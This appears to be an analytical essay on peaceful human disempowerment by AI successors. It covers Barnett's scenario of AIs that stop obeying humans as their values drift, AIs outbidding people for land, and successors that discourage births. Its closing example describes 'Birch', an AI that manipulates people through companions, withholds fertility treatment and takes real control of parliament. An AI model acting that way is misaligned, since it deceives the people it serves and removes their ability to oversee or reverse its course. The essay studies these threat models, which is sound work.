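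Barnett was clarifying his 2023 comment about how AI was most likely to go wrong. In that scenario, people use AIs for more and more work until they retire and hold power in title only. Almost all the AIs are content to work for people at first, but their values drift, and they eventually decide to stop listening. Humans then lose their influence or die out, which Barnett called very bad in the 2023 comment. Two years later, this was still his best guess about how things could go wrong, but he said he had not been clear about which kind of disempowerment he meant.

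In the story, the AIs that receive power in the peaceful transfer are helpful, but later AIs stop listening and want different things. The peaceful transfer and the early AIs' good conduct would therefore be poor evidence of what their descendants wanted.

Another participant asked Barnett about a case in which AIs break no laws. Over months or years they buy up farmland and use it for something else, until large numbers of people can no longer feed themselves. Barnett agreed that it would be bad to leave a large fraction of humanity destitute and dying, whether AIs or a human did it. But he thought it unlikely, because automation would create so much wealth that supporting everyone would be very easy. People could live on dividends, welfare, charity or help from relatives, and some would still have jobs that customers wanted a human to do, such as childcare.

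In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett made a related distinction between two outcomes. Humans might receive less than 1% of the world's income and still live very well, or AIs might keep them poor and oppressed. He considered the first outcome acceptable and roughly the default.

### Bidding against machines for land

Barnett had himself described how workers could lose the means to feed themselves, in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do any job a human can.) He writes an economy's output, Y, as

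Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Here L is labour, including the labour of AIs; K is capital, such as machines and buildings; W is land; and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1. Investment can produce more AIs and machines but not more land.

In a competitive market, the wage is aY ÷ L and the rent on a unit of land is cY ÷ W. Suppose that c is 0.1, and that labour and capital both grow a hundredfold while technology does not change. Output and rent both rise 63-fold, but wages fall by 37%. A worker must then work 100 times as long to rent the same field, while people who already own land are much richer.

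Barnett expects better technology to hold wages up for some time, but not forever. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. So he and his critic agree that AIs could outbid workers for land, but disagree about whether people would have enough income besides wages.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the most detailed case that people would have enough to live on after automation. They compare future humans to the citizens of Qatar, who make up about 6% of the country's workforce and receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. They calculate that if output and tax revenue in the United States grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay an average pension of over $150,000 a year. They concede that people who owned almost nothing before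 automation might live dreary lives or even starve, but consider this risk quite small for citizens of rich democracies.

The comparison with Qatar assumes that the state would keep favouring humans. Qatari citizens are rich partly because the state that shares out the money favours them, but in a peaceful decline humans might be losing their influence over the state. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, a 2026 essay by Kulveit, points out that a property right is often just a row in a database, which protects the owner only if someone powerful enforces it. Humans would also still have to pay for food, even if it were cheap. The economist Anton Korinek calls "post-scarcity" a misnomer for this reason in his lecture *The economics of transformative AI*.

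In the 2025 discussion, one participant worried that people who relied on welfare or charity would have no bargaining power. Another imagined AIs that outcompeted everyone fairly and ended up owning everything, including the rights to all water. A third thought weapons mattered more than work, because rulers had always needed the labour of the masses but usually treated them badly until firearms made large armies of ordinary people worth having. This participant thought AI weapons would make such armies useless again. Kulveit answered that people can often use one form of power to gain another, and that modern armies could already put down much larger crowds if economic and cultural pressures didn't restrain them.

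Even amid abundance, people could starve if an AI successor bought up the land they needed for food. The absence of violence would show only that the AI obeyed the law. Because it could feed everyone with a tiny share of its resources, letting them starve would be almost as strong evidence of unkindness as killing them. The evidence would be weaker if millions of separate AIs had each bought a few fields and none could have fed everyone alone.

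### A decline that nobody planned

The human population may fall whatever AIs do. *Who will make future humans?* reports that in 134 of the 237 countries and territories in the UN's 2024 figures, women have fewer than 2.1 children each, the number that keeps a population stable. As an article in Asia Times explains, birth rates fall when countries get richer, more urban and better educated, mostly because couples choose to have fewer children. If birth rates would fall just as far under a kind successor as under an indifferent one, the decline is no evidence about the successor's values.

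Human influence could fall in the same way, through a process that Kulveit and colleagues named "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. Companies, governments and audiences replace people with AIs a little at a time because the AIs are cheaper or better, and any that refuse to switch lose out to the rest. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as a gradual accumulation of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational.

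Humanity could decline peacefully without any AI aiming for that outcome. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. As computing power grows, wages settle at the value of the computing needed to replace the worker, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working alone would first lose out to teams of humans and AIs. If those teams' work expressed values that people alone wouldn't have chosen, the economy and culture could drift away from human values while humans still had jobs.

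David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's coauthors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in 2025 why this might end badly. He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and that soon they won't. Life might be comfortable for a long time, with cheap services and luxury apartments, but it would become frightening once the machine economy had doubled so often that land or energy was scarce again. Duvenaud imagines a family living happily on one acre, and the rest of society coming to see them as "criminally decadent", because the same resources could support perhaps millions of virtual beings that seemed more deserving.

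He also thinks that if 30% or 40% of people had no work and could spend all day blocking roads, governments would have to restrict protest or collapse. A decline that began peacefully could therefore end in force, possibly ordered by humans rather than AI.

Duvenaud accepts that humans might instead keep a small income forever, and calls this one of the fuzzier parts of his argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technology will advance without interruption while people lose control.

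According to a more pessimistic argument, ordinary human life would probably end within 10 to 80 years even if the AIs were fairly nice at first, none of them suddenly seized power, and the law protected Earth. AIs can copy and modify themselves, so the ones most eager to expand would end up with most of the resources, even if they started out rare. Once they had used up the rest of the solar system, Earth would be tempting, and few of the AIs able to take it would care about leaving it alone. Humans would have to die, leave, or turn themselves into something that could compete.

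Kind AIs might foresee this and agree on rules to prevent it while they were still the majority. They would also have more time if defending a planet were much easier than attacking one. The argument is strongest if the agreement needs to be in place within a year or two, which could be many generations for AIs that copy themselves quickly.

Low birth rates alone could not make humanity disappear within eighty years. If women had one child each, more than a billion people would still be alive by then. Even if nobody had another child, some of today's children would still be alive. If humans had vanished by then, many of them must have died early or become something else, and an observer would need to know whether they had been willing.

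When no AI plans the decline, a peaceful decline is mainly evidence about economics and human choices. It is evidence about a successor's values only if the successor could have changed what happened. Duvenaud suspects that competition favours "locust-like beings" that want growth for its own sake. He thinks it would be very strange if a process that killed or disempowered people by accident went on to build a future they would have endorsed. Wiblin suggested that the machines might still do something objectively valuable. Knowing that the decline was peaceful would not help settle which of them was right.

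### Steering people away from having children

A successor could also cause the decline deliberately. It could persuade people that children aren't worth the trouble, or offer them companions more agreeable than any human partner. It could raise the price of family homes or withhold fertility treatment.

Whether a peaceful decline is coercive depends mostly on what people know and what else they can do. A couple who understand what the AI is doing and why, and could easily have three children if they wanted, give informed consent when they decide to have none. The AI manipulates them if it deceives them, and coerces them if it takes away every decent way of having children, even if it never threatens anyone.

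Persuasion is the hardest case, because the AI may understand people far better than they understand themselves. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit compares humans dealing with such AIs to a five-year-old with her parents. The parents can change what she wants by coercion or manipulation, but often they only need to point out consequences or show her something new. An AI could persuade a generation not to have children without lying, by choosing which truths to mention.

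Kulveit notes that the law lets parents try to change a child's taste in food but forbids adults from changing her sexual preferences for their own advantage. One reader doubted that such laws exist, and another pointed to some countries' bans on conversion therapy. Kulveit suggests that human minds may need similar protection from AIs, though such protection may not work. A practical test of consent would be whether people kept to their decision after some months away from the AI, with advice from someone it didn't control.

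AI companions give people another option, which is not coercive in itself. But *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people form their values through culture, so AI companions and AI-made culture could change what people want before they decide whether to have children. Its claim that social media algorithms have already shifted elections goes further than the mixed evidence supports, but a companion that talks to someone every day could have much more influence than a news feed.

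When some people choose AI companions, others can also be left with fewer possible partners. In a town with 500 single men and 500 single women, all looking for a partner of the other sex, suppose 90% of each group choose AI partners. Each of the remaining hundred people then has 50 possible partners instead of 500. The AI has forced nobody, but their neighbours' choices have made it much harder for those who want a spouse and children. An AI that cared about the remaining hundred would help them find one another.

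High prices are not coercive if they only reflect scarcity. But if an AI raised the rent on family homes to discourage births, the rent would work like a fine for having children. The AI's intentions would be hard to observe, but rents could provide evidence of them. A shrinking population would need fewer family homes, so if those homes kept getting more expensive while small flats got cheaper, someone should investigate whether the AI was trying to discourage births.

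Whether withholding fertility treatment is coercive depends on who else can provide it. A clinic that turns a couple away has not coerced them if they can go to another one nearby. But if an AI successor controls all the clinics, drugs and medical knowledge, a couple who can't conceive without help have no alternative, and its refusal to treat them has the same result as sterilising them.

### Signs of a humane successor

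A humane successor would not have to keep human numbers up. If people really wanted few children, pressing them to have more would be meddling too. Humans might then die out even under a very kind successor, so the population curve can't show whether the successor is kind, indifferent, or hostile but patient.

The successor's honesty about the decline would be a better guide to its values. A humane successor would publish forecasts and explain its own part in the decline, for instance by admitting that its AI companions had cut births by a third. This honesty is most informative when the truth might make people resist, because even an AI with something to hide loses little by being honest about a trend that nobody minds.

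A humane successor would also help the people who didn't want to fade away, such as those who wanted to have children, govern themselves, or have a say in what happened to the galaxies. Helping them, like sparing them, is weak evidence that a successor is humane if it takes few resources. Suppose half of successors are humane and half are merely patient, and that 90% of the humane ones and 60% of the patient ones would provide free fertility clinics. The patient ones would do so to avoid trouble. Seeing the clinics would then raise the probability that a successor is humane from 50% to only 60%.

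By contrast, if 70% of humane successors and only 5% of patient ones would give up a hundredth of everything they owned to protect human families, then seeing a successor do so would raise the probability that it was humane from 50% to 93%. Successors might rarely face that choice, because leaving Earth to its people would take so little of what they owned. They would be most likely to face it when resources were scarce or rival AIs wanted the land. Observers also couldn't treat clinics, honesty and generosity as independent evidence, since a successor faking one would probably fake the others.

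Finally, a humane successor would keep the decline reversible for as long as it could. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. It adds that people could keep formal authority after losing their real influence. Even after a decline to a billion people, the population would return to 8 billion in about 150 years if women began having three children each, provided people still had the land, schools and medicine. Regaining control of an economy that nobody understood could be much harder. A successor that kept human institutions working, trained people to run them and obeyed their decisions would preserve people's ability to reverse the decline, which a hostile successor would have good reason to remove.

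### Two declines with the same population curve

Imagine two successors, Alder and Birch, on two copies of Earth. In both worlds women have one child each on average, and the population falls from 8 billion to about 1 billion over ninety years. Nobody dies early, and no law limits births.

Alder publishes a forecast every year and explains how much its companions contribute to the decline. Every few years, it asks people to spend a month without their companion before deciding whether to keep it. Anyone who wants children gets fertility treatment and a house with a garden, and Alder helps people who want a human partner meet one another. When rival AIs offer to increase its resources by 1% in exchange for Earth's farmland, it refuses because families live there. In the sixtieth year, an elected human parliament votes to switch off the companions for a decade, and Alder obeys. Births hardly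 change, because most people wanted only one child.

In Birch's world, the waiting list for fertility treatment is nine years long. Birch owns all the clinics and could shorten the list in a week. Rents on family homes rise although half the homes are empty. Companions change the subject when people mention babies, and assure anyone who persists that birth rates always fall in rich countries. As schools and maternity wards close, Birch fills the buildings with computers. The parliament still meets, but Birch drafts its laws, and no human knows how to run a power station.

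Women surveyed in Alder's world want about one child and have one. In Birch's world, twenty-year-olds want two, but by forty most say they only ever wanted one, so a survey of older people would not show what the companions had done.

Birch coerces the couples who need its clinics and manipulates many of the rest. It may not hate anyone, since an AI that only wanted the buildings might do the same. But it would have lost almost nothing by giving people what they wanted, so it must have almost no kindness, unless it had a reason observers couldn't see. Its peacefulness shouldn't reassure people about how it would treat other weak beings.

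Alder has given good evidence of kindness, especially by refusing the offer for the farmland. That doesn't show what it wants for the rest of the universe, since Carlsmith's paperclip lovers might have behaved just as well. But people in Alder's world can ask it, and they would have some reason to believe the answer, because over ninety years it told them things that might have turned them against it.
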